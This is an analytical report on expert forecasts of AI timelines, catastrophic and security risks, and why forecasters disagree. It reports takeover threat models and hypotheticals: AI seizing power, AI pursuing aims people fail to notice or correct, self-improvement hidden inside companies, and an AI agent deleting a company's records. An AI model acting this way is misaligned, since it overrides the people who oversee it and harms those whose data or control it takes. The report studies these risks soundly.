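Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on 27 November, he doubted that AI could enormously speed up its own development using a fixed stock of computer chips. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil sees around a 20% chance that such an acceleration will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%. Erdil himself gave a slightly lower estimate of 10%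 to 20% over the next three years. His median for full automation is 2040, though Patel doesn't specify whether that includes physical work.

Erdil's two numbers are consistent if he expects one of two quite different futures. Either the research loop takes off within about two years or, as he thinks more likely, it doesn't and automation takes much longer. A single median date would hide the first possibility, which would give a government less time to prepare.

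Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, gives the shortest timeline. According to Patel's summary of his view, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

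### How likely are the security effects?

In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as causes, followed by military systems that are autonomous or use AI.

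The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. Panelists gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. By 2030, the median estimates were 0.08% and 1%.

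With no scenario specified, experts' estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In September the institute asked four leading AI models a similar question. Their median estimate for 2050 was 6%, three times the experts' figure, but individual estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Experts also expect rapid AI progress to increase cybercrime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. Even $70 billion would mean slower growth than in recent years. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and they would pass $80 billion in 2031 if they kept doubling every three years.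 These figures count only financial losses that victims report, so they leave out most of what worries defence ministries, such as sabotage of power grids.

Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. The median expert expects that number to stay about the same through 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three do. Panelists who gave higher estimates argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

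LEAP's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July, covered AI's benefits, including economic growth, which matters for the balance of power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that under rapid progress the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Emerging economies would grow by about 6%, similar to their rate in the 2000s. Growth of 5% in advanced economies would be a historic boom, but people who expect an intelligence explosion usually have much faster growth in mind. Many panelists evidently think AI could match the best humans by 2030 and still take decades to transform the economy, as the normal technology view predicts.

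Foreign policy specialists have forecast the balance of power more directly. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, which received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents rated how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens. Their answers formed two clusters, with about 46% leaning towards concentration, 54% towards wide distribution, and only 10% scoring near the middle. They agreed much more about governance, with over 80% expecting fragmented rules. They also thought that AI in military systems would make war between great powers more likely, because of rushed decisions, faster cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous weapons.

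The CFR percentages are shares of respondents, so a 54% share does not mean a 54% chance. The same applies to the Atlantic Council's survey of 447 geostrategists in late 2025. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of them foresaw another world war within ten years. That figure covers war from any cause, so it doesn't measure how much AI adds to the danger.

MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative assembled the gloomiest panel. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, completed three rounds in late 2025, and MIT published the results in June 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.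 They estimated that cost-effective countermeasures would lower every risk but leave five above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. The experts disagreed about priorities. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% of the panel put them among their top three concerns.

### How much of the range is real disagreement?

| Forecasters and date | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
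|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2100 | 80%; if it happens, median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks, assuming no deliberate slowdown | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
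| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | None | Median 2040 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Same intelligence explosion as in Erdil's 20% estimate | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, assuming no slowdown | Within a year | About 33% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
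| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid, 5% overall |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | At least two more of the ten largest economies become authoritarian | 2040 | About 25% if progress is rapid |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | In 2031 | $46 billion if progress is slow, $70 billion if rapid |
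| MIT Delphi panel, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risk types |
| CFR respondents, April–June 2026 | Dozens of actors can build frontier AI | In 2035 | 54% of respondents expect it |

Within the LEAP panel alone, estimates vary widely depending on the question. The median expert gives a 62% chance of the smaller harm by 2050 and a 2% chance of the larger catastrophe, so changing the threshold alone changes the estimate about 30-fold. Moving the deadline for the larger catastrophe from 2030 to 2100 raises its probability about 17-fold, from 0.3% to 5%. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress multiplies the 2100 figure by five. By contrast, experts and superforecasters differed by only eight percentage points on the smaller harm.

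Different thresholds also explain much of the contrast between MIT's panel and LEAP. MIT's minimum of a million deaths is less than one eight-hundredth of LEAP's figure for a global catastrophe, and financial losses alone can meet MIT's threshold. LEAP's smaller harm event is closer to that threshold. Multiplying its 62% by the one-in-four chance that the event comes by 2031 gives about a 15% chance by 2031.

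Whether that agrees with MIT's results depends on how much the 18 risks overlap. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If all 18 were different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be little more than 10%. The actual figure must be between these extremes, since one cyberattack could count toward several of the risks. MIT's panel is probably more pessimistic than LEAP, but the published percentages don't show by how much.

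Definitions explain less of the gap in timing. The AI Futures Project has an earlier date than LEAP even though its test of skill is harder. It requires AI to beat top experts, while LEAP requires it to beat a 90th-percentile professional. LEAP's other conditions do push its date back, because the system must also be on sale at a limited price, succeed in every non-physical occupation, and convince most of the panel. These conditions could add years, particularly if one occupation takes AI much longer to master.

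The estimates also depend on assumptions about policy. LEAP's AGI question let panelists account for a slowdown, and in Wave 9 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. But such a restriction might not delay development, because a company could keep using the model internally.

Even so, LEAP's median expert gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Erdil gives about the same chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029. Although Erdil was the sceptic in his debate with Kokotajlo, his date for a 20% chance is about ten years earlier than the LEAP median's. Some of the gap may come from timing, since LEAP's panelists answered six months earlier, before METR's estimate and the mathematics results of October.

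Christiano's view of the danger also differs from LEAP's by more than definitions can easily explain. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. LEAP's panelists, also assuming rapid progress, gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. These are estimates of different things, since a takeover might not kill that many people. But to reconcile them, one would have to believe that most takeovers would leave at least 90% of people alive.

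### Doubt within each expert

The spread in a panel's forecasts has two sources. Experts disagree with one another, and each expert is also unsure. Murphy and colleagues found that each source accounts for roughly half the variation in LEAP's forecasts. Statisticians separate the two like this:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts

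Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Suppose experts' central dates for AGI have a standard deviation of ten years, and each expert's own forecast does too. The total variance is 100 + 100 = 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 years. If the experts came to agree on one central date, the standard deviation would fall to ten years, a reduction of less than a third.

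LEAP's range of 2039 to 2065 for AGI summarises how uncertain a typical expert was about their own forecast. It does not mean that half the experts chose dates inside that range. The full spread is wider because experts also disagree with one another.

### Who is missing from the panels

These surveys include few serving officials. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. It has no category for civil servants, intelligence analysts or military officers. In the CFR survey, 12% of the respondents who described their work were in national government.

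Officials may know about classified military systems and rival programmes that outside experts can only guess at, and they would have to decide how to respond to a sudden advance. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, and the Future of Life Institute have started to study their views with a survey of national security practitioners, which IST calls the first of its kind. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes what participants took from a meeting about the results.

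Experts outside the West are also scarce, particularly in the surveys about geopolitics. Among CFR respondents who gave a location, 84% were in North America and only 3%, or about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific, though many of the questions depended on what China will do. The Atlantic Council's sample was more diverse, with citizens of 72 countries, but about half its respondents were American and just under a fifth came from the Global South. Chinese specialists might know more about how Beijing would react to an American lead, which is central to any forecast of preventive war.

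A panel's make-up can change its headline result. In the CFR survey, 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected a few actors to control frontier AI in 2035, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or over. The oldest group was the largest. About 57% of the other two groups combined expected concentration, so leaving out the oldest group would have reversed the survey's narrow majority.

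## Why do informed people disagree so widely?

Part of the spread in these forecasts comes from how people word the questions, which better definitions can fix. The rest is disagreement about the world, and settling it requires evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

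### How wording moves a forecast

For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) collected forecasts in autumn 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labour", when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the "every task" milestone by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

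An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap is therefore very odd, but other surveys found even larger gaps. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers put the date for every task at 2061 and the date for full automation of labour at about 2138. In 2022 the two dates were 2060 and 2164.

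Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who feared a war or a ban on research had a reason to give a later date for occupations. Before answering the question about occupations, researchers also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may have still had that difficult case in mind when they answered. The word "occupation" may also have made them think more about physical work, or about when employers would actually replace people.

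Both questions told researchers to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. That instruction is easy to overlook, and even Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. If many of the researchers read it that way too, part of the 69-year gap reflects how slowly they expect employers to adopt AI. Fear of disruption explains most of the gap less convincingly, because it would have to delay science by decades.

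Forecasts also depend on the form in which researchers are asked to answer. When researchers gave a probability for each of several fixed years, the 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task was 34 years away. When they gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities, it was 17 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight to produce the widely quoted date of 2047.

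Estimates of danger are just as sensitive to wording. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Researchers who were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. A catastrophe can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, but naming a cause makes it easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording. Graduates who saw example odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates.

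Forecasting websites need questions that someone can eventually mark right or wrong, so they choose narrow milestones, which AI tends to reach sooner. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but the question defined parity as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. LEAP's experts gave a much later date for AGI, partly because their definition covered nearly all the non-physical work in every office job.

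### Can present methods reach general ability?

Sarma and colleagues trace the real disagreement to three cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. The most basic is whether developers can reach AGI by adding computing power and data to today's methods or need fundamentally new ones.

The case for today's methods starts with "scaling laws", the regular way a model's errors fall as developers use more computing power and data. Each doubling cuts the error by about the same fraction. If that fraction were 5%, ten doublings would cut the error by about 40%. The pattern has held while computing power grew by several orders of magnitude, and supporters of today's methods see no principled reason for it to stop. They also take the breadth of what models learn, from medicine to programming, as a sign that the models are picking up something general. If human-written text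 runs out, they expect developers to train models on text that other models produce.

Sceptics reply that a falling error rate on familiar material does not guarantee competence on unfamiliar problems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models lack an internal model of how the world works and cannot plan properly. Developers could also run out of good, publicly available human-written text, by one estimate between 2026 and 2032. The strongest version of the sceptics' argument is that present systems cannot invent the methods that would replace them. Automating AI research would then produce more systems of the same kind, and progress would have to wait for a human breakthrough.

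AI's recent results in mathematics have weakened that argument. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Within three years, AI was solving leading open problems. It is now hard to argue that present methods can't produce new ideas. But computers can check proofs, and sceptics can reasonably ask for similar progress on work that computers can't check, such as military plans or diplomatic strategies.

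The two sides are also vague about where "present methods" end. People who trust scaling allow for incremental improvements in design, while the milder sceptics say that AGI needs "targeted" innovations. A forecaster could switch sides just by describing the same improvement as targeted rather than incremental. Sarma and colleagues suggest a more useful test, which is whether a single model that costs $10 billion or more to train gets better at unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long projects, or only at the usual benchmarks.

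### How fast does capability turn into use?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because it will be tested cautiously, as self-driving cars were, and because workplaces will need to be reorganised around it, as they were for electricity. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add further checks. Much of what an organisation's staff know is not written down where an AI could learn it, so each industry, and sometimes each company, may have to run its own trials. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, and societies limit how quickly anyone can run those.

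They add that tests make AI look more useful than it is. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. But the exam rewards recall, which is what language models do best. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and it is harder to mark because reasonable lawyers disagree about the right strategy.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. The team concedes that there is still no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but it cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Those doctors typed in a treatment plan and asked whether they had missed anything, without waiting for a hospital to buy a system and train its staff. In another study, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

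The team also disputes the limit on testing. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the team argues that the two decades self-driving cars needed show how inefficiently past AI learned from experience. A system that learned from fewer examples would need fewer miles on the road. This is a good argument against treating the limit as fixed, but the comparison understates how much experience a teenager needs, because a new driver has already spent at least 15 years learning how objects and people move.

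The figures for doctors and lawyers also count anyone who uses AI at all, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor predict when institutions will rely on it for decisions that matter. Both can be important for security. An official who drafts a sanctions policy with a chatbot changes how the government works without any procurement, but an air force can't put a new targeting system on its aircraft without going through procurement.

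Early studies of productivity gave mixed results. In a controlled trial by METR in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of Danish workers found little effect on the labour market up to early 2024. Both studies covered much weaker models than today's. Even at the time, they could not settle the argument, because a new technology can take decades to raise measured productivity, as electricity did. Economists call this pattern a "J-curve", in which companies first spend on training and reorganisation and the gains show up later. Weak productivity figures can therefore mean either that AI is spreading slowly or that a large gain is on its way.

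Sarma and colleagues think this crux may be the hardest to resolve step by step, because people who expect rapid diffusion are mostly thinking of future systems that could speed up their own introduction. How an ordinary company uses a chatbot today is weak evidence about how such systems would spread.

### How fast can AI speed up its own improvement?

The third crux, takeoff speed, also has competing definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff slow if that takes decades or centuries. Christiano defines it by economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the fastest economic change in history. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, nearly four times what LEAP's median expert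 expects in advanced economies in 2050 after rapid AI progress.

The argument for a rapid takeoff depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The researcher Tom Davidson built a mathematical model of this loop and found that even partial automation speeds up further progress. Under a wide range of his assumptions, AI could go from slightly speeding up research to replacing human researchers within a few years. Much of this could happen inside a company before outsiders noticed.

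People who expect a more gradual takeoff accept much of this. They point out that AI will speed up research slightly, then moderately, before it does so dramatically. Each stage would give governments some warning if companies release their models or report what the models can do.

Others expect bottlenecks to limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose that experiments and other steps that AI cannot accelerate take a tenth of research time. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would be only ten times faster. Research could reach the 2,000-fold speedup in *AI 2027* only if those steps shrank to less than a two-thousandth of the original research time. AI might achieve part of that reduction by choosing better experiments and running fewer of them, but it would still need chips to run them.

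Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas is another bottleneck. They cite a study of more than a billion citations that found new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If the same is true of AIs that do research, a million copies of one model might produce far less than a million times the insight of one copy. The AI Futures Project agrees that conformity could slow research, but says that direct measures of algorithmic improvement show the field advancing very quickly.

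This crux is the easiest to investigate, but AI companies hold most of the evidence. Their internal records would show how much work AI does and how much faster research goes as a result. Sarma and colleagues warn that these are different things. If easy discoveries are running out, a company might automate more of its research just to maintain its old pace. Companies also have commercial reasons to emphasise AI's contribution, so governments would learn more from records that independent evaluators could inspect.

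### Three kinds of forecaster

People who agree on one of these questions tend to agree on the others. Sarma and colleagues describe three archetypes and split one of them in two because it covers such a wide range.

| Forecaster | Are present methods enough? | Spread into use | Self-improvement | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with small improvements | Rapid | AI research accelerates sharply | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
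| Paradigm shift advocate, milder | No, but targeted innovations will do | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, more sceptical | No, a new approach is necessary | Not specified | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Possibly | Slow | May be fast inside companies | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Narayanan and Kapoor are economic sceptics. Sarma and colleagues class *AI 2027* as the most detailed statement of scaling maximalism, but it fits the label awkwardly because its research loop depends on better algorithms, which scaling maximalists are supposed to treat as incidental.

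### Electricity, cryptocurrency or a new species

Some disagreements are more fundamental than these questions. The Federation of American Scientists lists six reasons why the three camps it describes talk past one another, one of which is that they have different ideas about who is acting. If an AI agent deleted a company's records, the mirage camp would blame whoever oversold the product, the normal technology camp would ask why the company gave the agent access to the records, and the autonomous power camp would ask what the agent was trying to do. Each response leads to a different remedy, and someone who thinks AI can never be an actor will see little point in researching its goals.

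The camps also study different things. One analyst follows test scores, another follows failed government purchases, and another thinks about systems that do not exist yet. Each may be right about their own subject. Even "safety" can mean preventing accidents, stopping malicious users or controlling an AI with its own aims.

A forecast depends most directly on which historical comparison the forecaster chooses. If AI is like electricity, its effects will take decades, because factories took decades to reorganise, and people will stay in charge, because electricity has no goals. If AI is like cryptocurrency, speculators will invest heavily, most of the promises will fail and prices will crash. If AI is like a new and more intelligent species, it will compete with people for resources and probably win. Forecasters who start from any of these comparisons have assumed the pace, the danger and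 the right policy before examining AI itself.

New facts may do little to reduce the disagreement, because people can interpret the same fact to fit whatever they compare AI to. For example, technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Someone who compares AI to cryptocurrency sees a bubble. Someone who compares it to electricity sees power stations being built long before manufacturers learn to use them, and someone who compares it to a new species sees a future rival gaining resources.

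A comparison is more useful if the forecaster says which feature it depends on. The electricity comparison depends on the need to rebuild workplaces, so it suits hospitals and armies better than AI companies' own research. The species comparison depends on AI developing aims that conflict with people's, and on people failing to notice or correct them. Engineers can test for both, which nobody could do with evolution.

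People also disagree about what counts as evidence. The AI Futures Project recalls a column from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases, while "base-raters" expected little to happen because most of the world, most of the time, does not change quickly. The growthers were right, but the team admits that other scares, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. One memorable success does not show how often growthers are right.

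Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to distinguish risks that are known to exist from "speculative" ones, whose true probability might be zero. They put catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals in the speculative group. They argue that without similar past events or a precise model, any probability is a personal judgement and too weak to guide policy. The AI Futures Project answers that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a known risk, has no agreed probability either. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. That is a fair reply to the claim that the two kinds of risk are different in principle, but the top of that range is only two and a half times the bottom, which makes it much easier to plan with than the range for AI.

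Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. The Federation's analysts note that some people rely on thought experiments because the worst risks might arrive before anyone could observe them directly. The same reasoning could justify alarm about almost anything, so it needs some support from tests of real systems.

### Who pays for forecasts, and who makes them?

The companies that spend most on AI often make the boldest predictions about it. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a combined total of more than $300 billion in 2025, mainly on AI infrastructure. Risking that much money shows that they take AI seriously. But a company might also invest because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it doubts that AGI is close. Its spending and its forecasts then make each other look more credible without adding independent evidence. Prediction markets, where people bet on future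 events, have a similar weakness. Someone with shares in an AI company can profit from moving the odds, especially on distant questions that attract few bets.

Philanthropists pay for much of the independent work, and many of them already worry about AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published two of the most influential models of AI timelines, including Davidson's. It also paid for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), in which economists forecast fairly modest growth. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a widely signed open letter on AI safety in 2023, funded the Federation of American Scientists' report, which presents the sceptics' case fairly. Funding didn't dictate the answers in these cases, but it can influence which questions people study, and these funders pay more attention to forecasts of catastrophe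 than to forecasts of ordinary failure.

Selection starts earlier, when people choose their careers. People who doubt that AI will become impressive are less likely to spend a decade building it, and those who think it harmless are less likely to work on its dangers. Researchers in the 2023 survey who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it. They may have learned something others missed, or they may have started thinking about it because they were already worried. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so the survey could also over-represent people with strong views.

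### How much can the pace of progress explain?

A simple calculation shows how much of the disagreement about catastrophe could come from disagreement about the pace of AI progress. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose that everyone accepted those two figures and differed only about *p*, the probability of rapid progress. Each person's total would be:

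total risk = *p* × 10% + (1 − *p*) × 2%

Someone certain of slow progress would get a total of 2%, and someone certain of rapid progress would get 10%. Everyone else would fall in between, so totals could differ by at most a factor of five. Most people are less certain. If one person gave rapid progress a 10% chance and another gave it 90%, their totals would be 2.8% and 9.2%, just over a threefold difference.

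The estimates of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues were even closer together. The middle half put the probability of rapid progress by 2030 between 6.7% and 20%. With the same two risk figures, their totals would range only from about 2.5% to 3.6%.

But published estimates of the chance of catastrophe can differ by a hundredfold or more, and in one debate two groups of forecasters gave estimates about 250 times apart. Someone whose total estimate is 0.1% can't have reached it from these figures, however slow they expect progress to be. They must either think AI at any given level of ability is much less dangerous than the median expert does, or be answering a different question.

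Using only two scenarios is a simplification. Adding more would not widen the range as long as everyone agreed that the risk in each was between 2% and 10%. However, the rapid scenario covers both AI that slightly surpasses the best humans and AI that far exceeds them. If everyone agreed that true superintelligence carried a 50% risk, their totals could differ by a factor of up to 25. The maximum difference also depends on the deadline. For a catastrophe by 2030, the median estimates were 0.08% and 1%, which differ by a factor of about twelve.

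Most of a hundredfold gap must therefore come from disagreement about what powerful AI would do and whether anyone could stop it. In the written reasons that the Forecasting Research Institute collected, some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, while others did not. Two people could agree on every date in *AI 2027* and still disagree widely about that.

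Economic forecasts show a similar pattern. Karger and colleagues asked people how likely rapid AI progress was, what economic growth they expected overall, and what growth they expected if progress was rapid. Among economists, disagreement about AI's effects explained more of the difference in growth forecasts than disagreement about its pace. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

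In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to be growing 3.5% a year by 2050, while some theorists discuss growth of around 30%. Those theorists may expect more from the same AI, or imagine a much more capable AI than the scenario describes, or both. The method also assumes that everyone pictures the scenarios the same way. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, were inconsistent with one another.

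Forecasters who give the same number may still disagree. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a report on an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people with similar forecasts often had opposite reasons for them. Some thought AI companies' high valuations and new data centres were signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enough revenue to justify them.

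The same thing can happen with catastrophic risk. An analyst who gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and accepts the figures of 10% risk with it and 2% without it, gets a total of 6%. So does an analyst who gives rapid progress only a 10% chance but puts the risk at 42% with it and 2% without it. The two would give the same answer to a survey question about total risk. If rapid progress then began, the first would raise their estimate to 10% and the second to 42%.

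## Have debate and new evidence narrowed the gap?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people with opposing views of AI risk to debate for weeks or months, and hardly anyone on either side changed their mind about the long-term danger. New evidence has changed views more, at least about timing. Since 2025 many forecasters have come to expect earlier and larger effects from AI, but those who already expected the most have shifted in the same direction, so the gap between the two views hasn't necessarily shrunk.

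### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons.

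The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it used a method called reciprocal scoring. As Hadshar explains in a summary of the AI results, participants gave their own forecast for each long-range question and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to the others' actual forecasts. The institute also offered prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

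Four months of discussion did not materially change the forecasts of either AI experts or superforecasters, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Few minds changed even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

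They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs, and did so more freely on long-run questions, where they would not soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the long run, though someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive late would do the same. Stronger evidence is that these participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

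Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suggested that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, which could make them more willing to accept arguments that humanity might go extinct. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

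Different expectations about timing explain little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate therefore fell only from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

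### Who forecast better?

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on them. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The institute looked at the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

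| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Rapid improvement in language models drove all four of these results, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence than to four independent ones. A single piece would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if the results were independent.

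The experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters' on climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts also underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity by more than the superforecasters did. A general habit of expecting fast progress would have helped a forecaster on AI but led to large errors on climate technology.

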